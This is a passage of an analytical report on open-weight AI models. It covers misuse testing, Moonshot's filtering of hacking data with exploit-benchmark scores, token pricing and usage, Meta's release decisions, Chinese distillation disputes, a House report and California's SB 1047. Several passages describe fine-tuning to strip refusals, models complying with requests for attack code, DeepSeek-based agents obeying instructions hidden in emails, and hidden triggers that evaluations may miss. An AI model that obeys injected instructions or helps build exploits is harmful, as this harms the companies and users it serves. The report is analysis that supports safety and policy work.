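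According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities but went ahead. The case for the release is that it added little marginal risk, because open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had already scored about as well. The International AI Safety Report's warning about total risk applies to that argument.

OpenAI's approach is a clear improvement on testing only the version with its refusals intact, and other open-weight developers could copy it. But it gives only a minimum estimate of what attackers could do with the model, because an attacker in 2027 will have the same weights and better fine-tuning methods than OpenAI had in 2025. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that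 it is safe".

Zhang proposes that developers state exactly which attacker they have in mind before they test, including the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time. A test that assumes an amateur working for a weekend gives little evidence of what a state laboratory could do.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has given the most detailed public example of a developer trying to reduce a dangerous ability in an open model. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and cut material on cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing the weights.

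Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training, although the company had not set out to teach it this skill. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint. It has three attempts to build an attack that lets it run any code on the target, with the software's normal defences on.

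| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent on a 21-task test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

Removing the hacking data reversed only about a sixth of the progress Moonshot had made since K3. Further training had added about 57 points, and the removal subtracted 9.5. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but a tool that works four times in five is still nearly as useful to a criminal as one that works nine times in ten.

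Even the 9.5 points may be partly luck. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, as the last column shows. A larger test could give the same percentages, but if Moonshot used 21 tasks, the cut changed the result by two tasks.

Moonshot's figures suggest that hacking is hard to separate from programming, which Casper and colleagues had listed as an open question. Finding a flaw in software takes many of the same skills as fixing one, so a model that learns to program well also learns much of what it needs to attack software. Biological knowledge may be easier to separate, because a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing anything about viruses.

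However, Moonshot did not test filtering in its strongest form. On the Kimi blog, it describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so the model kept anything K3 had already learned about hacking. O'Brien's group, by contrast, filtered the data before training their model. The comparison also doesn't show how K3.1 Pro would perform after someone fine-tuned it on the missing material, as a determined attacker would try to do. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which stops most amateurs but not a government or a well-funded gang.

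Moonshot did achieve its more modest stated goal, which was to keep its open weights from extending what freely available models can do. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test, and with them it came out slightly behind. Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro was weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison leaves out the closed models' safeguards. According to NIST, the American standards agency, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks when British and American government testers asked. If K3.1 Pro is as compliant, a criminal could find it more useful than a closed model that is better at hacking but refuses to do it.

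Still, Moonshot published a comparison with and without its safeguard, which developers rarely do. Maier suggests asking other developers of open and closed models to do the same. Such comparisons would be useful, especially from an independent tester with a larger set of tasks.

The forecast that the community would build safeguards has partly come true. Honest users have a range of tools, and filtering offers some real protection against biological misuse. But nobody has yet shown a safeguard for a capable open model that stops a well-equipped attacker, and Amodei's 2023 challenge to find guardrails that people can't easily remove remains unmet.

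### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, and several concern whether filtering training data can work at the scale of a frontier model. The data includes text in many languages, and whether a document is dangerous often depends on context. If a filter misses something, the developer may find out only at the end of an expensive training run. It is also unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering, since they can learn more from the few documents that slip through. Filtering would not stop a model from working out a dangerous method from harmless texts, and nobody can yet predict whether a model could do this.

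They also call for training methods that make a model resist tampering, better tests of what tampering can do, and ways to trace modified models as they spread. Staged release is probably their easiest proposal to put into practice. A developer first offers the model through its own service, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before publishing the weights. That is long enough to notice an obvious problem, but probably too short to catch a careful criminal or run a laboratory trial.

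Developers also haven't agreed on when a model becomes too dangerous to release. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They borrow general thresholds and argue that, compared with closed developers, open developers should act on warning signs earlier because they can't add protection after release. Three of the eight authors work at Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 had refused none of Epoch AI's requests for attack code a few weeks earlier. The company's next release will show whether it follows the paper's recommendations.

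## Competition, prices and adoption

Openness advocates such as Howard and Zuckerberg also argued that open models would keep a few companies from controlling AI. "Control" is too vague to score, but researchers can measure four related things: what models cost, how much people use open models, how many developers can build capable models, and where the money goes.

### Prices

Businesses usually pay for AI by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Any company with enough computers can sell access to an open model, so competition pushes the model's price towards the cost of running it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software to many companies' models, could buy OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 from two companies and the open model DeepSeek-V3 from 16.

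Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. Weighted by use, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science questions.

Open models have a smaller price discount over closed models of nearly equal ability. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of the price. An open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 cost 30% as much as Fable. These comparisons are rough, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job.

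Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen. For example, Mozilla estimates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 costs about a sixtieth of what it did 45 months earlier. Competition from open models explains part of the fall, as does competition among closed companies. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter, fell 13.6% in July 2026, entirely because customers moved to cheaper models. Many moved to DeepSeek, but OpenAI's closed GPT-5-Nano accounted for 85% of the tokens that OpenAI added that month. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price fell by another 23.2% in August.

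Open models don't always stay cheap. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens by 2.3 to 4.6 times. But when the price of an open model rises, customers can look for another company that runs it, which users of a closed model often can't do.

The forecast that open models would make AI cheaper was borne out.

### Usage

On the two gateways that publish figures, open models went from a minority of tokens to a majority in about a year, but their share of spending is much smaller.

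| Source | Period | Where | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vaughan-Nichols | August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% |
| Tunguz | 2026 | OpenRouter | 69% | – |
| heise online | Reported in October 2026 | Vercel | Over 70% | – |

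The August figures, from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), imply that an open token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* counted only tokens from models he could label open or closed. The highest figure is from heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

None of these figures covers all AI use. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably use open models more than other buyers do. Gateway data also excludes subscriptions such as ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

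Vercel counts only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), which leaves out Nvidia and Meta. It values every request at the developer's list price, ignoring discounts. Open-weight models' share of tokens can also be much larger than their share of customers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, when such models processed 29% of its tokens. A few heavy users probably account for much of the growth.

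The gateways also miss a lot of open use. Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks, which runs open models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on its customers' customised models alone. The ten most used models on OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* processed about 147 trillion tokens in a week in early December, roughly half of what Fireworks would process in a week at that rate. Lambert calls all the existing measurements "incredibly imprecise".

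Most of the people and organizations doing the counting have an interest in the result. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee on the credits it sells, and both gateways gain when customers spread their requests over many developers. Mozilla campaigns for openness. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source software, and Meta commissioned the research behind the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025).

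 Still, the main finding of Nagle and Yue's 2025 paper, that closed models dominated, was hardly the one an openness advocate would have wanted.

### Why buyers pay more for closed models

Nagle and Yue found that many customers were paying for closed models that cost more and scored lower than an open alternative. They calculated that moving those customers to the better open model would cut average prices by more than 70%. Across the whole market, that would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025, though they extrapolated that figure from OpenRouter, which has a small share of the market.

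They suggest that customers may face switching costs, trust familiar brands, distrust foreign models or not know about the alternatives, but they could not tell these explanations apart. They also accept that customers may care about qualities that benchmarks don't measure. If so, part of the $24.8 billion pays for those qualities.

Vercel's 2026 data point towards those unmeasured qualities. Changing models on its gateway takes one line of code, and among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their use to different models. Switching can't be very hard for them, although it may be harder for a bank that has to retest its software and consult its lawyers. Loyalty doesn't explain much either. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July after its three-week suspension, use returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in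 ten of the teams using it were new to it.

Mozilla lists several advantages of closed models, though it would have reason to play them down. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so it would win about 63% of comparisons. Closed services also usually come with security and privacy certifications. Lambert argued in Interconnects that closed models cope better with a user who constantly brings new problems, an ability that benchmarks with fixed questions measure poorly.

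### Cheap work and the frontier

A company that sorts a million customer emails can pick the cheapest model that is good enough. It might pay much more for a slightly better model to rewrite its payment software, because a mistake there costs far more than the tokens.

Vercel's gateway shows this pattern. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of July's coding tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of coding spending. Competition among cheaper models is fierce. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. Across all uses, Anthropic received 65% of spending on 30% of the tokens, and its average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of all other developers. Part of that rise came from the return of Fable 5, an expensive model.

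Open models have started to compete for work that customers pay more for. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and they account for all of the increase in open models' share of spending in July. The four largest closed labs' share fell to 89%, after staying at or above 93% for the previous seven months.

The closed labs' revenue still rose because the market was growing so fast. Total spending on the gateway rose 37% in July, so spending on everything except the four open-weight developers must have risen by at least a quarter. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was also seeking a valuation near $1 trillion, although open models were only months behind. Neither spending nor valuation measures profit, since a lab can spend more on training than it takes in. Investors may also be wrong about how long the closed labs' advantage will last.

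RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) found that every model at the frontier was closed, and Lambert counted four substantial sellers of closed models. RedMonk, an analyst firm whose clients include Google and Amazon, also compared 42 American models, 64% closed, with 17 Chinese models, all open. More developers make models just behind the frontier. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax and Nvidia.

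Use of open models is concentrated, as Lambert observed in February. Two DeepSeek models processed about three fifths of the tokens in that top ten. That share gives DeepSeek less power than it would give a closed developer, because others can run DeepSeek's models.

In Interconnects, Lambert forecasts that the frontier labs will become "an oligopoly that looks like the cloud market today", with a larger but more widely shared open-model economy beside them. This lasts only as long as the closed labs keep finding valuable tasks that open models can't yet do. If they stopped, their best work would become routine within months and its price would fall.

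The forecast that open models would keep a few firms from controlling AI has partly come true. Most customers can now avoid the leading labs for routine work, but those labs still build the strongest models and earn most of the money. Howard's version, that restricting models would concentrate power, is untested because no government has imposed the strict limits he feared. He also worried that companies would become stronger than states, which their share of tokens doesn't measure.

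### Meta closes its best model, then returns

In July 2024, Zuckerberg forecast that Llama would be the industry's most advanced model from 2025. His company, Meta, had done the most to make open weights normal. Llama 4, released in April 2025, got a middling reception from users and on independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Critics also accused Meta of training the model on test questions, which a Meta executive flatly denied at the time (Fortune, 2026).

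Meta then set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang and spent nine months rebuilding how it trained models. On 8 April 2026 the group released Muse Spark with closed weights. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because Meta offered outside developers only a private preview. Meta's shares rose 6% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

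Meta did not clearly explain why it kept Muse Spark closed. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), it describes a model built for its own products, such as WhatsApp and its smart glasses, and says it hopes to "open-source future versions". In a technical post the same day, Meta wrote that the model was within safe margins "given its deployment context" and credited part of its safety to guardrails around the model. That safety finding therefore did not cover an open release, though Meta did not give this as its reason.

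Outsiders offered their own explanations. *Life After Llama*, from DeepLearning.AI, described Meta as positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Osmani, a software engineer, thought competition, safety and regulation all pushed Meta towards caution, and hoped it would reconsider. The commercial explanation seems most likely, since Meta had spent billions of dollars on the overhaul and its previous open model had disappointed.

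Within four months Meta had partly reversed course. It signed the July letter in favour of open weights, and on 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised more such models and wanted lower American barriers so that these could compete with Chinese ones.

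The larger release came on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two high-end desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training because the weights would be public. The licence limits commercial use and lets "many developers", though not all, use the model for free. By early December, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it as the best American open model.

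Critics of relying on open models can point to those six months as proof that a company can stop releasing open models whenever its strategy changes. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) give an economic reason to expect this. Using data from the model-hosting site Hugging Face, they estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so a developer needs a long-term reason to keep releasing weights. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that if open developers do rely on distillation, closed companies are covering part of the open developers' costs.

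The usual reply is that others had taken Meta's place before it left. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that for a year all the open models people discussed had come from China, whereas before that they had almost always been Llamas. After Muse Spark, GLM-5.2 came out in June and Kimi K3 in July, and more and more American firms adopted Chinese models.

Other developers have replaced Meta as sources of open models, which is a good reply to anyone who thought open release depended on Meta. It is a weaker reply to the broader objection that open release depends on companies choosing to continue it, because the replacements are mostly companies too, and Alibaba already keeps some of its best Qwen models closed. Several developers are less likely to all stop at once than one developer is to stop, unless something such as a shortage of money affects them all.

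Businesses that had built on Llama could keep running it after April 2026 and lost only access to newer versions. That loss matters little for sorting emails but a lot for writing software, where a year-old model is far behind.

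## China and the American lead

Most of the developers that replaced Meta as leading sources of open models are Chinese. Advocates of restriction had warned that Chinese companies and the Chinese military would use American open models to catch up, while advocates of openness had warned that the rest of the world would build on Chinese models if the United States held its own back.

### Two warnings from November 2024

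Clear versions of both warnings appeared within days of each other. On 1 November 2024, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) described how Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military use. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, accepted that open models were valuable for innovation but wrote that "their deployment to enhance the capabilities of foreign militaries raises concerns". This is closer to a worry than a forecast, because it gives no date and doesn't specify how much a military would have to gain.

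The openness warning came from Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, who expected a "global open source standard for AI models" comparable to Android on phones (Fortune, 5 November 2024). He suggested that China's models would become that standard if the United States faltered. The prediction is conditional and has no deadline. It also suited Meta, which wanted the standard to be Llama and was then promoting the model for American national security work.

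### Llama and the Chinese military

Cheung was writing about ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence, situational analysis and mission support. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters story published by Dawn, reports that six researchers from three Chinese institutions described the tool in a June 2024 paper. Two of the institutions belong to the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, a small model even then.

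ChatBIT probably didn't help the PLA much. Cheung wrote that it appeared to do well in demonstrations and to beat comparable models, but the researchers did not explain how they had measured performance or say whether anyone was using it in service (OODA Loop, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Reuters that he didn't see how anyone could keep China away from such technology, because its best scientists work so closely with American ones (Pakistan Today, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*).

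Chinese military researchers also used closed American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters story, describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one, researchers from a PLA cyber-warfare unit wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it entirely inside military networks. Researchers at a university with close links to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for monitoring social media, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

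Open weights give an army one clear advantage because it can run them on a network with no outside connection. The PLA no longer needs American weights for that. House investigators reported in November 2026 that a July tender for a PLA cyber training facility required DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

The forecast that American open releases would help arm China's military has partly come true. Chinese military researchers adapted Llama, but nobody has shown that this gave them an ability they would otherwise have lacked.

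### Chinese leadership without American restrictions

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with those from the rest of the world or even pulled ahead. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. In December the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American one was several months behind.

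That is roughly the future Clegg warned about, but it happened without the United States restricting the release of weights. American companies kept their best models closed by choice, and Meta itself did so for several months in 2026. Chinese companies mostly published the weights of theirs and charged much less. The commission describes a feedback loop in which wide use helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more use.

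Clegg's forecast has therefore partly come true. "Dropping the ball" is broad enough to cover a commercial decision to keep models closed, and Chinese models lead among open ones. They are not yet a global standard, since most spending still goes to closed American models. The narrower claim, that restrictions would hand the field to China, is untested because no ban was passed. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a version of this claim, arguing that fear of open models is ceding ground to China. That fear may have influenced some companies even without a ban.

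The outcome doesn't fit the restriction advocates' warning much better. China's open models passed Meta's, but they should have trailed them if China had caught up by copying Llama. Chinese engineers surely learned something from Meta's published methods, but the most serious accusations of copying concern closed American models.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the company of using large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3. Moonshot denied the accusation and credited its own innovations. Stan (2026)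 reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the administration.

Researchers disagreed about whether the dates fit the charge. Fable 5 had returned from its three-week suspension on 1 July, only 15 days before Moonshot unveiled K3. China's Ministry of Commerce cited the short interval between Chinese and American releases as a reason to dismiss the charge, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 explains most of K3's ability, because training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes much longer than 15 days. They don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers. Experts quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, stressed the lack of evidence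 and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

The administration considered sanctions on Chinese developers and limits on American use of their models. Some government departments had already banned DeepSeek, but private companies were free to use Chinese models, as Slashdot noted that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction any company he found guilty of distilling American models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out the irony of the complaints, since Anthropic had trained its own models on huge amounts of internet text without asking permission.

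American businesses mostly opposed a ban. Nearly 200 startups asked the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, and the Chinese ministry quoted their request. The companies behind the July letter also opposed a ban, as did Amodei, whose company was the alleged victim. On 16 November Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Four months after the accusation, lawmakers were still proposing limits on the use of Chinese models in particular kinds of work.

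In 2023, restriction advocates wanted developers to hold back dangerous weights. The 2026 proposals would instead have banned American customers from using weights that were already public, while leaving everyone else, including criminals, able to download them.

### How much distillation explains

The dispute over whether Chinese developers depend on distillation matters to both sides. If they do, they are acquiring abilities from closed American models through the models' answers, and keeping weights secret protects less than restriction advocates hoped. The short lag between open and closed models would also depend partly on continued access to closed ones, which would weaken the openness advocates' claim that open development can keep pace on its own.

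American companies were the first to publish numbers. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and said they had set up over 24,000 fake accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, but it can see data on its own accounts that outsiders can't.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and hid behind grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They wrote that Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable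 5 data to train K3. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies list the American models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of those models came out later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mistake is a reason to treat their other specific claims with some caution. It doesn't refute the general charge, which Anthropic's account data also support.

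China's government has given two answers to the distillation accusations that are hard to reconcile. In July the Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and asserted that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The same month, at a meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. A commentary from China's Fudan University, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), also calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

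The Chinese officials are right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and it is not illegal. The American agencies also accept it as a legitimate research method. They object that the Chinese companies used false accounts to get the answers, in breach of the American companies' terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

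The second view is more plausible, though distillation probably matters a lot. Developers train a leading model on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens from American models would be a tiny part of the total. But answers from a stronger model can have an outsized effect when developers add them at the end of training. Reuters found that researchers in Shanghai needed only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build a set of 10,750 examples for further training a large Qwen model. Sixteen million exchanges could supply many such sets. But distillation can't replace the computing power or engineering needed to train the underlying model, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work.

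In April, Kratsios made the official view testable by arguing that developers who depend on distillation would struggle to keep up as American companies got better at detecting it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). If American companies manage to block most distillation, he will have been right if the lag grows well beyond a few months, and the two people who spoke to Reuters will have been right if it stays the same. Chinese developers kept up through the rest of 2026, but nobody has shown that they had lost access to American models by then, so the forecast remains untested.

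### The House report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the report was meant in part to judge whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairmen concluded that no American open model yet matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

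The investigators used three companies as case studies, which IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes:

| Company | Use of Chinese models | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models for customer support | About 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and 250,000 case summaries |
| DoorDash | 25 approved model families from Chinese developers | Six months to replace one model, almost no time for most others |
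| Anysphere | A Moonshot model underneath Composer 2, its flagship coding model | Became public only after an independent developer identified it |

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees presented the companies as examples of a wider risk and did not accuse them of breaking the law. DoorDash also signed the July letter that Microsoft (2026) published, and its engineers' choices help explain why.

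The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Small American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' chairmen think AI models could be worse, because a developer can modify a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

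Composer 2 supports the chairmen's point about tracing models. DoorDash's experience counts against their point about cost, since replacing most of its models would take almost no time and the hardest case six months. Unlike phone network equipment, a model can be replaced without physical work on site. Fears of dependence apply mostly to future versions. The chairmen cite new licences that require some large customers to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to its best models. Neither change would take away a model that a company has already downloaded.

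The chairmen made 12 recommendations, which Smalley (2026) summarises in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They asked the government to support American open-weight models, evaluate Chinese ones systematically, and keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. An "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside a product, which would have revealed Moonshot's model inside Composer 2. The chairmen also wanted scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. These limits are much narrower than a general ban, and many openness advocates had already asked for government support of American open-weight models.

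### Evidence of harm

Running a model on American servers greatly reduces the chance that user data will reach China, as the committees acknowledged. The remaining fear is that the model itself will behave badly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a finding that AI agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions (CNAS 2026). An attacker might, for instance, hide such an instruction in an email to a company whose AI assistant reads customers' messages. The finding suggests weak safety training. It isn't evidence that DeepSeek planted the weakness, and a company can test for it before using the model.

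Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a downloaded Chinese model leaked an American company's data or sabotaged its work. Many engineers use these models and can watch what leaves their own servers, so they would probably have noticed obvious problems. A hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances would be easier to overlook. The chairmen warned that ordinary evaluations may miss such behaviour, which also makes their warning very hard to disprove.

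The committees also point out that American companies and the Chinese military use some of the same model families. That alone does no harm, because their copies are not connected.

The best evidence of real damage comes from South Korea. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The committees, citing public reports, wrote that the attacker used a Chinese open source tool for testing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. Advocates of restrictions had warned about this kind of attack, although the attacker could have reached the model through DeepSeek's own service, and a closed model might have worked as well. Neither limits on American releases nor a rule against American contractors using DeepSeek models would have kept the model from the attacker.

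## Did safety regulation end open release?

In 2024 openness advocates predicted that SB 1047, a California bill introduced that February by Senator Scott Wiener, would make companies stop publishing the weights of their models. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take precautions before release. The governor vetoed it, so the prediction was never tested. California, New York and Illinois have since passed milder laws, the European Union's AI Act has begun to apply, and companies have kept publishing weights.

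### The forecasts about SB 1047

Howard's *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a comment he sent to the bill's authors in April 2024, repeated his 2023 argument that the makers of general-purpose tools can't guarantee nobody will misuse them. If the law held them liable anyway, he wrote, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could create such tools. He also expected compliance costs to keep small developers out, and thought AI would become less safe with fewer outsiders able to look for problems.

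In a Fortune commentary, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) predicted that a mandatory kill switch, which would let developers shut down their models, "will devastate the open-source community". She reasoned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody could delete.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill favoured closed models. The firm argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch, and that developers would probably leave California rather than choose between an insecure model and a large fine. It had a financial stake in the outcome because it had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, including some open-source developers.

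Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the forecast that would have been easiest to check. In a letter of 7 August 2024, she wrote that developers' "natural response" to liability for other people's misuse "will be to stop releasing open-source models" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer, told a San Francisco audience in July that he would have a hard time knowing how to comply with the California bill, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. After the veto, Ng (2024) wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that open source "came closer to taking a major blow than many people realize".

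Some critics, including Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the bill's goals but wanted changes "so that it does not harm the open-source community" (Mozilla, 2024).

According to the liability argument, lawyers will tell companies not to publish model weights because the companies could be sued for misuse they can't stop. For example, a stranger could spend a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a published model to remove its refusals of dangerous requests, then use it in an attack, and the state could sue the company for failing to foresee this. A closed developer could ban the attacker and tighten its filters, but a company that has published its weights could do neither.

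The argument about shutdown is that if the law requires every developer to be able to switch its model off, nobody can lawfully publish weights, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

### What the amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill several times before the legislature passed it at the end of August. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Understanding AI reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model that summer, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. The bill would therefore probably not have covered any open-weight model then available.

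Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its letter that at least three existing models, including that Llama model, already exceeded a threshold in the bill. That threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, measured the computing power used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, and Llama had not been made that way.

People who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model legally became its developer. Below that threshold, the original developer stayed responsible for the modified model, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047*. The rule protected startups and hobbyists who adapt models, but it left the company that published the weights with the liability that Howard and Lofgren had warned about.

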